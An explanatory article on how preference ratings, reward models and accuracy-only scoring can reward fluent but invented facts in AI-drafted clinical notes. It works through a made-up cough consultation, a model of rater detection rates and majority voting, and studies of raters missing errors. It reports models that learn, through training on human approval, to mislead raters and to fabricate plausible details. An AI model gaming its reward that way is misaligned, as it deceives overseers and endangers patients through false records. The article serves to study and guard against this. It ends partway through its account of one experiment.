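# Preference ratings that reward fluent but invented facts in clinical notes, and rubrics that guard against it

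## How preference ratings work, and what it means for a clinical note to be faithful

A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same input is better. AI developers pay people to make many of these judgements, then train language models to produce more of what the raters picked. The method spread because most people can recognise the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. It works less well when raters can't detect the most important fault in a text just by reading it.

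Many clinics now use software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, and a draft sometimes contains a finding or a drug that nobody mentioned. A clinical note is good only if it matches what happened in the consultation, and a rater can't check that without going back to the recording. If raters prefer a draft with invented details because it reads well, training on their choices pushes the software to write more drafts like it.

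### Collecting the comparisons

In the usual arrangement, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater sees one prompt and two completions and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which forces a choice because there is no midpoint. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. Projects treat ties differently. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of a program's behaviour, a tie counted half for each side, and pairs that the rater called incomparable were left out of the data.

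Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A rater comparing two notes that each contain an invented drug will still pick a winner, and the data won't show that the drug was an error. Raters also have habits that their instructions rarely cover. They tend to prefer longer answers, particular formatting and text that agrees with the user, and the opening words sway them more than they should.

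### From choices to scores

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a model, usually a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single score. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that output A beats output B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

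Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

The reward model is fitted to the raters' choices. For each pair, the training program computes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the rejected output has the higher score, and adjusts the model to reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. If 70 of 100 raters prefer B to A, the best fit puts B's score log(70/30), or about 0.85, above A's, regardless of the raters' reasons.

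The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its predictions. A high score therefore doesn't establish quality, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training, by its calibration, and by how the model trained on it behaves. Under the formula, a large enough gap in quality also makes the choice nearly certain. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* added a constant chance of rater error, however large the gap. This helps with slips of attention but does little about raters who all make the same mistake, because a shared mistake looks just like a shared preference.

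### Training on the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Left unchecked, the optimiser would chase quirks of the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

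where x is the prompt, y the output, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen copy. D_KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution: the best model takes the frozen copy's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that solution to skip the separate reward model. Rearranged, it expresses the score of an output as β times the log of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both outputs share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for a pair becomes

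$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, but an implicit one inside the language model. He also notes that DPO weights every pair equally, so a choice made because of layout counts as much as one made because of a wrong dose.

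A program, as well as a person, can choose the preferred response. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, applied DPO to summaries of hospital stays. They generated eight candidates per prompt, used software to check each claim against the patient's record, and built 1,513 pairs in which the chosen summary had better support than the rejected one. They also required both summaries in a pair to contain similar numbers of checkable claims, since otherwise a summary could be chosen because it was vague.

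Many papers call the frozen copy the "reference policy", but here that phrase always means the written rules that tell raters how to judge.

### What an AI scribe does, and who signs

An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition converts it into a transcript with the speakers separated, and a language model drafts the note, sometimes using the patient's existing record. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the record.

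The clinician remains responsible for the final note, so their review is the main safeguard. O'Kane and colleagues worry that this review weakens as drafts improve, because a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. The same weakness affects paid raters, who have even less information than the clinician because they weren't in the room.

A made-up case illustrates the problem. A man phones his family doctor about a cough. He has had it for ten days, is bringing up yellow phlegm with no blood, and gets a little breathless on the stairs. He has no chest pain and gave up smoking five years ago. The doctor says she can't examine his chest over the phone. She thinks the cause is probably viral, suggests fluids and paracetamol, and asks him to come in if he gets more breathless, develops a fever or is still coughing in a week. Here are three possible notes of the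 call.

| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Telephone call. Cough ten days, yellow phlegm, no blood, a little breathless on stairs. No examination possible. Probably viral. Come in if worse. |
| B | History: ten-day productive cough, yellow phlegm, no blood or chest pain, mild breathlessness on stairs, ex-smoker. Examination: chest clear on auscultation. Assessment: probable viral infection. Plan: fluids, paracetamol, come in if more breathless, feverish or still coughing in a week. |
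| C | Telephone call. Cough ten days with yellow phlegm, no blood or chest pain, a little breathless on stairs. Stopped smoking five years ago. No examination possible by telephone. Probably viral. Fluids and paracetamol. Come in if more breathless, feverish or still coughing in a week. |

Auscultation means listening to the chest with a stethoscope. Nobody did that.

### Faithful, factual, and the kinds of error

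A note is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Liu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they require that evidence support a claim, not just that the claim be plausible. A note can have either property without the other. If the man's lungs were clear that day, Note B would be factual on that point but still unfaithful, because nothing in the call could have established it. If he was hiding a relapse into smoking, Note C would be false but still faithful, because the scribe correctly recorded what he said.

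Faithfulness also depends on which source the note is checked against. A note can be faithful to a transcript that is itself wrong, and a rater who has only the transcript would not catch the error. O'Kane and colleagues report a speech recogniser that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also tends to miss the "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" that patients use to answer questions.

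Four things that raters easily confuse look like this in the cough case:

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The source neither states nor supports it | "Chest clear on auscultation" |
| Mis-recorded fact | The source contains it, but the note gets it wrong | "Cough for ten weeks" |
| Omission | The source contains something important that the note leaves out | No mention of the breathlessness |
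| Reasonable inference | The source doesn't state it, but it follows from the source by ordinary clinical knowledge | "Productive cough", because he is bringing up phlegm |

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, gave six clinicians a decision tree along these lines. For each condition, drug or action in a machine-written summary, the clinicians first checked whether it appeared anywhere in the patient's notes. If it didn't, such as a follow-up plan that no note mentioned, they marked it "Not in Notes". If it did, they looked for incorrect details, such as a statement that a patient "ambulated independently" when, according to the notes, he used a walker, and for missing details that could mislead. They graded incorrect and missing details as critical if the mistake could harm the patient's present or future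 treatment, and as minor otherwise. For example, naming the wrong type of catheter as the one that drained the bladder was a minor error.

The clinicians graded severity for incorrect and missing details but not for "Not in Notes", so an invented follow-up visit and an invented allergy would fall into the same category. For training, the most useful distinction would be between serious and minor inventions, because critical information, meaning content that could change a patient's care if wrong, can be invented as easily as it can be recorded incorrectly.

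Inferences are the hardest claims to classify as faithful or invented. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a patient's creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) improves after fluids, where the record contains the fluids and the creatinine values but doesn't establish the trend. They label that "Not Addressed", and reserve "Not Supported" for claims that the evidence contradicts. The false chest finding in note B would be "Not Supported" if the doctor mentioned that she couldn't examine him, and "Not Addressed" if she simply moved on to the plan. It is equally invented either way, but the scoring rule that Liu and colleagues used to pick winners deducted 3 points for a contradicted claim and only 0.5 for an unaddressed one. The measured rate of invented facts therefore depends partly on how evaluators define them.

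### What PDQI-9 rates

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, is a rating scale common in research on AI scribes. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) tested it by having physicians rate admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, well before language models wrote such notes. Raters score a note from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely") on nine attributes, for a total of 9 to 45. Four attributes concern content (accurate, thorough, useful and up to date), and four concern the writing (succinct, organized, comprehensible and "internally consistent", meaning free of contradictions). The ninth, "synthesized", asks whether the note shows that its author understood the patient's condition and could plan the care. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposed framework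 for evaluating AI documentation, the scale is best suited to outpatient consultation notes, and a study in emergency medicine found that it did poorly at distinguishing good scribe notes from bad ones.

Only one of the nine items deals directly with invented facts, and it does so loosely. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reproduces the item's wording: an accurate note "is true. It is free of incorrect information." This definition covers whether the note is factual but not whether the consultation supports it, and a rater without the recording has to judge accuracy by how plausible the note seems.

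Researchers who study AI scribes have adapted the scale in different ways to account for invented content. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, gave raters the audio and transcript and added a yes/no question on whether any inaccuracy came from invented content. They also asked raters which note they preferred, with "I prefer both equally" as a third option. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* instead includes "Free from hallucination" as one of ten scored items, worth 5 of 50 points.

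Adding up item scores can rank a note with a false finding above an accurate one, as the cough case shows, again with made-up numbers. Note A gets 5 each for being up to date, accurate, succinct and consistent, 4 for comprehensible, 3 each for useful, organized and synthesized, and 2 for thorough, for a total of 35. A careful rater catches the false finding in note B and gives it 1, the minimum, for accuracy. With 4 each for useful and succinct and 5 for each of the other six items, B still totals 39. If the rater misses the finding and gives 5 for accuracy, B totals 43.

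### Why a hurried reader picks B

Most hurried readers would probably miss the invented finding. "Chest clear on auscultation" is an ordinary line in a note about a cough, and nothing else in note B conflicts with it, because B omits that the consultation took place by telephone. Next to B, note A looks as if its writer skipped a step, because it has "no examination possible" where B has a result. Note C is entirely faithful and nearly as complete as B, but it also lacks an examination result and has no headings. To prefer C, the reader has to know that the result should be missing, and that means opening the transcript.

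The doctor who signs note B puts on record a normal chest examination that never happened. Suppose the man rings back a week later, still coughing, and a colleague takes the call. She reads that his chest was clear last week and may well give it a few more days. If he does come in and she hears crackles at the base of one lung, she may assume from the record that they are new and misjudge how long he has had pneumonia. From note A or C, she would know that nobody had listened to his chest yet, which in a breathless ex-smoker is a reason to see him that afternoon.

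## Theory: how a missed error becomes a reward

A simple model can show how often raters have to miss an invented fact before training rewards it. It also predicts what happens when a developer collects more ratings, takes a vote among raters, or trains harder on the result.

### A model of one comparison

Suppose raters compare two notes of the same consultation. One is fluent and contains an invented fact, and the other is plainer and faithful. Each rater notices the invented fact with probability q, the detection rate. A rater who notices it prefers the faithful note 95% of the time. A rater who misses it has only the writing to go on, and prefers the fluent note 75% of the time. The 95% and 75% are illustrative numbers, not measurements. The invented note then wins with probability

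$$P(\text{invented wins}) = 0.05q + 0.75(1-q) = 0.75 - 0.70q$$

This is above one half whenever q is below 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. The last column below shows how much higher a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to score the invented note.

| Detection rate q | Invented note wins | Its score lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | +1.10 |
| 0.2 | 61% | +0.45 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 |
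| 0.8 | 19% | −1.45 |
| 1 | 5% | −2.94 |

The break-even point depends on the two assumed preferences. If raters who miss the error pick the fluent note 90% of the time, q must exceed 0.47 for the faithful note to win. If raters who notice the error pick the faithful note only 60% of the time, perhaps because nobody told them that a false finding outweighs good layout, q must exceed 0.71. Better detection therefore helps much less when raters don't know how heavily to weigh the errors they find.

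Training can magnify a score lead as small as 0.45. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of the invented note by $e^{0.45/\beta}$, where β sets the drift penalty. If the frozen copy invents a chest examination in 10% of its notes on telephone calls, the trained model would do so in 21% of them with β at 0.5, and in 91% with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but it also makes the invented note more likely.

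### Random slips and shared blind spots

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with fluency, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a fraction ε of all choices flips at random. A win rate of p becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

which moves p towards one half but never past it, as long as fewer than half the choices flip. Take raters who always notice the invented fact, so that the invented note wins 5% of the time. If 20% of their choices flip, it wins 23%, and its score deficit shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21. Even if 40% flip, it wins only 41%. The reward model still learns that the faithful note is better, although the developer needs more comparisons to be sure of it.

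A shared blind spot can instead reverse the ranking. When q, the chance that a rater catches the invented fact, falls from 1 to 0.2, the reward model goes from scoring the invented note 2.94 below the accurate one to scoring it 0.45 above. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 61% rate at which they prefer the invented note.

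### Why a majority vote can make things worse

Many projects ask several raters to judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each rater independently picks the invented note with probability p, the majority of three picks it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Voting amplifies whichever preference the individual raters have:

| Detection rate q | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
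|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 9% | 5% |

With 25 raters at q = 0.2, the invented note would win about 87% of the votes. The developer would have paid for 25 judgements per pair and received a dataset that looks cleaner but has more wrong labels.

These figures assume that raters notice errors and choose between notes independently. That is unlikely, because some inventions are much easier to spot than others. At the opposite extreme, every rater catches the same 20% of inventions and misses the other 80%, while their tastes in writing still vary independently. A majority of three then picks the note with the invented fact 68% of the time, and a majority of five 72%. This rate levels off at 80% for very large panels, which reject the note when raters can see the invention and pick it when they can't.

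Under this kind of dependence, voting can reverse a correct preference. At q = 0.45, a single rater picks the invented note 43.5% of the time, so training on individual choices would favour the faithful one, but a majority of seven picks the invented note 51% of the time. As the panel grows, the detection rate needed to protect the faithful note rises from 0.36 to 0.5. If all raters made identical choices, voting would leave the 61% unchanged.

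Some evidence suggests that raters' errors overlap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge whether computer programs were correct. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If raters had erred independently, the correlation between two of them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The correlation was probably higher because raters used the same shortcut. In a pilot, they mostly tried each program on two or three simple inputs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, combined crowd workers' error marks by taking the most common answer. The combined marks still undercounted factual and faithfulness errors compared with the researchers' own check, and the shortfall was larger in text written to sound assertive.

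Majority voting also discards what the minority noticed. If five independent raters each have a q = 0.2 chance of noticing the invented fact, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, but the others can outvote that person. A soft label, which uses the split in votes as the training target, would preserve the disagreement but still favour the note with the invented fact. To do better, somebody has to ask the dissenter what they saw and check it against the transcript.

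### Three rewards, and why training pulls them apart

So far q has been fixed, but training changes it because the model learns which inventions raters miss. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that explain how. The true reward is what the developer wants, which for a clinical note means an accurate and complete record of the consultation. In practice, only experts with the source and enough time could supply it. The human reward is the judgement that developers can feasibly collect, usually from individuals with limited time. The learned reward is the reward model's approximation of those judgements, and it is the only one the optimiser uses.

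Quirks of the reward model can make the learned reward differ from the human reward, and people can often spot the results. For example, if a model learns to repeat a phrase because repetition raises its score, a rater will see the repetition and reject the output. The human reward differs from the true reward wherever raters have a blind spot, and raters don't reject the resulting outputs because they miss the errors.

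Optimisation widens both gaps. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A model can raise a note's score by recording more of what happened, but a short telephone call contains only so many facts. Once the note includes them all, any extra clinical detail has to come from outside the call.

A second made-up example shows the effect on detection. Suppose 80% of the frozen copy's notes are faithful, 10% contain an obvious invention, such as an X-ray result in a note about a telephone call, and 10% contain a plausible one, such as a clear chest. Training uses the same 95% and 75% preferences, with β at 0.5.

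| Kind of note | Raters notice the invention | Wins against a faithful note | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | | | 80% | 64% |
| Obvious invention | 80% | 19% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Plausible invention | 10% | 68% | 10% | 36% |

Before training, raters notice 45% of the inventions on average, but they miss more of the plausible ones and reward them. A developer who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that q was safely above 0.36. Training then makes the plausible inventions more common. Afterwards, 36% of notes contain an invention, up from 20%, and raters notice only 11% of the inventions. To the developer, the software seems to have improved, because raters now find an error in 4% of notes, down from 9%.

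So we can't assume that raters will catch the new model's errors at the rate measured on the old model's. Wen and colleagues found this kind of decline outside medicine: raters accepted more wrong answers from the model after training than before. A higher β would limit both the harm and any benefit from training on the ratings.

### When grading gives no credit for "not stated"

Raters who miss errors can reward invention. A scoring rule that gives no credit for admitting that information is missing can also encourage it, even when the grader catches every error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, made this argument about the benchmarks developers use to compare models. A revised version appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

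Their account begins with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model that fits its training text well will still produce false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One patient's chest finding also follows no pattern. If the transcript doesn't contain it, the model can at best write what is usual for such patients.

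Later training could teach the model to leave such facts out, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing an invented fact.

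If a recording is muffled where the doctor gives a dose, and a model's best guess is right 60% of the time, then under the usual scoring guessing earns 0.6 points on average and "dose not audible" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy long used in school exams, which is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and tell the model so in advance. A guess with probability p of being right then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing is better than abstaining only above 75% confidence, and the 60% guess has an expected score of −0.6.

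In their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the choice between methods. They gave four leading models of the time 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who ranked methods by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every error penalty they tried. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show that models trained under accuracy scoring invent more facts.

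Clinical notes differ from quizzes in two ways. First, "no examination possible" is often the right answer rather than an abstention, so a grader with the transcript can give it full marks. Second, a hurried rater lacks the answer key that a benchmark usually has. Suppose the grader catches only 20% of wrong doses and awards the full point for the rest. With a penalty of 3, even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, which still beats "dose not audible". The penalty would have to rise from 3 to 19 to make guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence again. Giving the grader the transcript and time to use it looks more practical.

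The two sources of reward can also combine in one system. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism of benchmarks to reward models. If a reward model scores long, confident text above accurate text, training shifts towards detailed fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats scoring rules and raters' preferences as separate explanations of hallucination. This distinction is useful because the two need different fixes; for example, giving credit for "not stated" won't help if raters can't tell when it is true.

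### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that incentives are the root of the problem. A transformer, the design behind current language models, continues text according to statistical patterns. They argue that it cannot detect that a fact is missing or withhold an answer, so better scoring changes only the style of what it makes up. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a store of verified facts and blocks the ones that fail.

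Models can write "I don't know" as they can any other text, and the models in the Nature study abstained more often as the stated stakes rose. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't withhold answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that errors of this kind aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov could answer that such abstentions are learned patterns with no insight behind them. That may be true, but a learned habit of writing "not examined" in the right places would be enough for a clinical note. Their case for outside checking is stronger, and it holds even if they are wrong about the cause of the errors.

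A more troubling objection is that models may be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes this ability from calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. In the paper's simulation of a well-calibrated model with a typical ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an ability at the upper end of the range the paper reports from the literature, it still meant discarding about 28%. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found a similar limit when training six models to abstain. On 36% of questions, the model was wrong and too confident for the method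 to flag it.

This probably applies only partly to scribes. If it applied fully, a strict penalty would produce notes full of gaps. Yona and colleagues studied short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, and explicitly excluded errors that contradict a source text. A scribe can check whether the transcript mentions a chest examination. The muffled dose is closer to the questions they studied, because the transcript may not settle it.

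There is also little direct evidence on how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a model's ignorance and its incentives as causes, but don't separate them by experiment. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, still lists the role of incentives as a hypothesis. It calls for studies that assign reward schemes at random, then measure invented answers, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. The closest study so far is *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which trained several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Incentives therefore have some effect,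 but its size in clinical notes is unknown.

Companies may not adopt a remedy even if it works. Wei Xing argues in The Conversation that companies selling to consumers have reason to leave things as they are, because users want confident answers and working out when to abstain takes extra computation. Clinics may differ, since a doctor has to sign the note and take responsibility for it. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstained is deliberately simple. Like the "Not in Notes" label, this scheme ignores how serious an invention is.

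### Why the choices alone don't reveal q

All the results about preference ratings depend on q, which a developer can't derive from theory or recover from the preference data. If the invented note wins 61% of comparisons, raters may be noticing 20% of inventions and choosing as the model assumes. They may instead be noticing 34% but have a stronger taste for fluent writing, picking the fluent note 90% of the time when they miss the error. Or they may be noticing every invention and still preferring the fluent note 61% of the time. The reward model learns the same lead of 0.45 in each case, but the developer would need to give raters the transcript if they can't see the error, or different instructions if they see it and don't mind.

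To measure q, a researcher has to know where the invented facts are and ask raters to point them out. q will also vary with the task. A clinician with the recording and ten minutes will catch more invented facts than a crowd worker with two notes and no source. Both will spot an invented X-ray during a telephone call more easily than an invented finding of a clear chest.

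## Controlled experiments: what raters miss, and what models learn from them

Researchers have measured how often raters miss errors either by planting errors in a text or by checking the text themselves and comparing their findings with the raters'. The main experiments, from 2023 to 2026, used general questions, news articles, stories and computer programs. None used clinical notes, and nearly all tested models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current AI scribes. Their findings about how people read are more likely to apply.

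### Attentive raters who don't check

Hosking and colleagues hired two groups of crowd workers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The other group marked which of ten types of error it contained, such as a false fact, repetition, a refusal to do what the prompt asked, or a statement that misrepresents the prompt. For the summaries, the prompt contained the whole article, so this last error, which the researchers call inconsistency, is close to unfaithfulness in a clinical note.

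The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and false facts and inconsistencies much less. As with other preference data, the scores alone don't show whether people missed these errors or didn't mind them.

The raters were paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in texts that answered a different prompt, raters scored these below the other text in more than 97% of pairs. This shows that the raters read the texts, but not that they looked anything up, although the instructions told the people marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A similar check on clinical notes, such as hiding a note about a knee injury among notes about coughs, would catch anyone clicking at random, but a rater could pass it without opening a transcript.

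Raters also marked more false facts and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts, even though neither kind of error depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence every other mark. In these texts, a bad impression led raters to mark errors that weren't there. A tidy note with headings and a full examination would probably have the opposite effect and make its errors harder to see.

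### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either cautiously or assertively, and hid these instructions from the raters. They also checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | False facts: raters found | False facts: researchers found | Inconsistencies: raters found | Inconsistencies: researchers found |
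|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The raters marked the fewest false facts in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found the opposite. The inconsistency figures matter more for clinical notes because the raters had the source on the same screen. Even so, they marked inconsistencies in only 2.6% of the assertive texts, while the researchers found them in 19.3%.

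These figures can be used to estimate q, the detection rate. In assertive texts, raters marked false facts at 9% of the researchers' rate. Individual raters caught more than that, because the combined marks leave out errors that only one person caught. If four people judged each text independently, a combined rate of 9% would correspond to a q of a little under 20%. The estimate is crude, since raters sometimes flag true statements and the researchers checked only some of the texts. But it is well below the break-even point of 36% in the simple model of one comparison.

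Raters also preferred confident texts. Overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and at 0.53 with complex language. Assertiveness may have raised the quality ratings, or better answers may sound more confident. The cautious texts got the worst scores, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the low scores can't be attributed to tone alone.

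Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. However, Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, by a different method, and the comparison involves only a few models that differ in many other ways.

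### Planted errors and the pull of length

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions varied in length, in spelling and grammar, and in the number and seriousness of false statements. The researchers then edited the answers by hand so that each had the intended faults. Two groups compared the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts.

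They reported the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so a gap of about 174 Elo points equals a gap of 1 in Bradley–Terry scores.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| About 100 words, three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About 100 words, three major errors | 1025 | 892 |
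| About 50 words, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| About 50 words, three major errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, so the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts preferred the short correct answer, which would win about 69% of the time. With crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. With experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270.

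No one needed a source to catch these errors. One answer recommended relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Some crowd workers may well have noticed the errors and picked the longer answer anyway. Wu and Aji also asked GPT-4 to compare the answers, and it sometimes pointed out the major errors in its explanation but still preferred the longer answer.

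The experts did better, but their leniency toward minor errors would be a concern in clinical work. Three minor errors, which were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, lowered a long answer's rating about as much as halving its length did. A wrong number rarely matters in an answer about stress, but in a clinical note it could be a dose. These experts had no special knowledge of the subjects and spent only about two minutes on each comparison, so specialists might well be stricter. The experts also judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are less certain than the crowd's.

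Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4 but not the crowd workers, who could still rate accuracy without looking up facts. Even on accuracy alone, the crowd workers rated short answers with major errors 955 and short correct answers 963.

Hosking and colleagues had a more hopeful result. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, which tracked the errors more closely than the other group's scores did. The researchers take this as a sign that looking for errors first makes people give them more weight. That is plausible, but because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, someone who disliked a text for any reason may have marked it down on everything. Together, the two studies suggest that a list of criteria changes how raters weigh the errors they find more than how many they find.

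### Raters who could test the answer

Programmers have an advantage over readers of clinical notes because they can run code to see whether it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers themselves checked 517 answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and found errors in 52%.

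All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, and seven searched the web or read documentation, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

When the researchers asked people why they had missed an error, seven blamed ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors, but with only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a real link. People were most likely to miss errors when checking took effort, for example when it meant setting up the code or reading long documentation.

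The participants asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code inside the answer. The equivalent for a clinical note would be a link from each statement to the part of the transcript that supports it. "Chest clear on auscultation" would then have no link, or a link to the doctor saying she couldn't examine him. Kabir and colleagues didn't build or test such a tool, so their study doesn't show how many more errors it would help people catch.

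### What models learned from approval

Wen and colleagues trained models on signals that imitate human approval, then measured how this affected raters' judgments. In the main task, a model received a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the question, the story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

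The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students from the freelancing website Upwork. The researchers started with 45 and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who agreed with everything the model wrote. Raters earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one. They had the source, a financial reason to use it and some proven skill.

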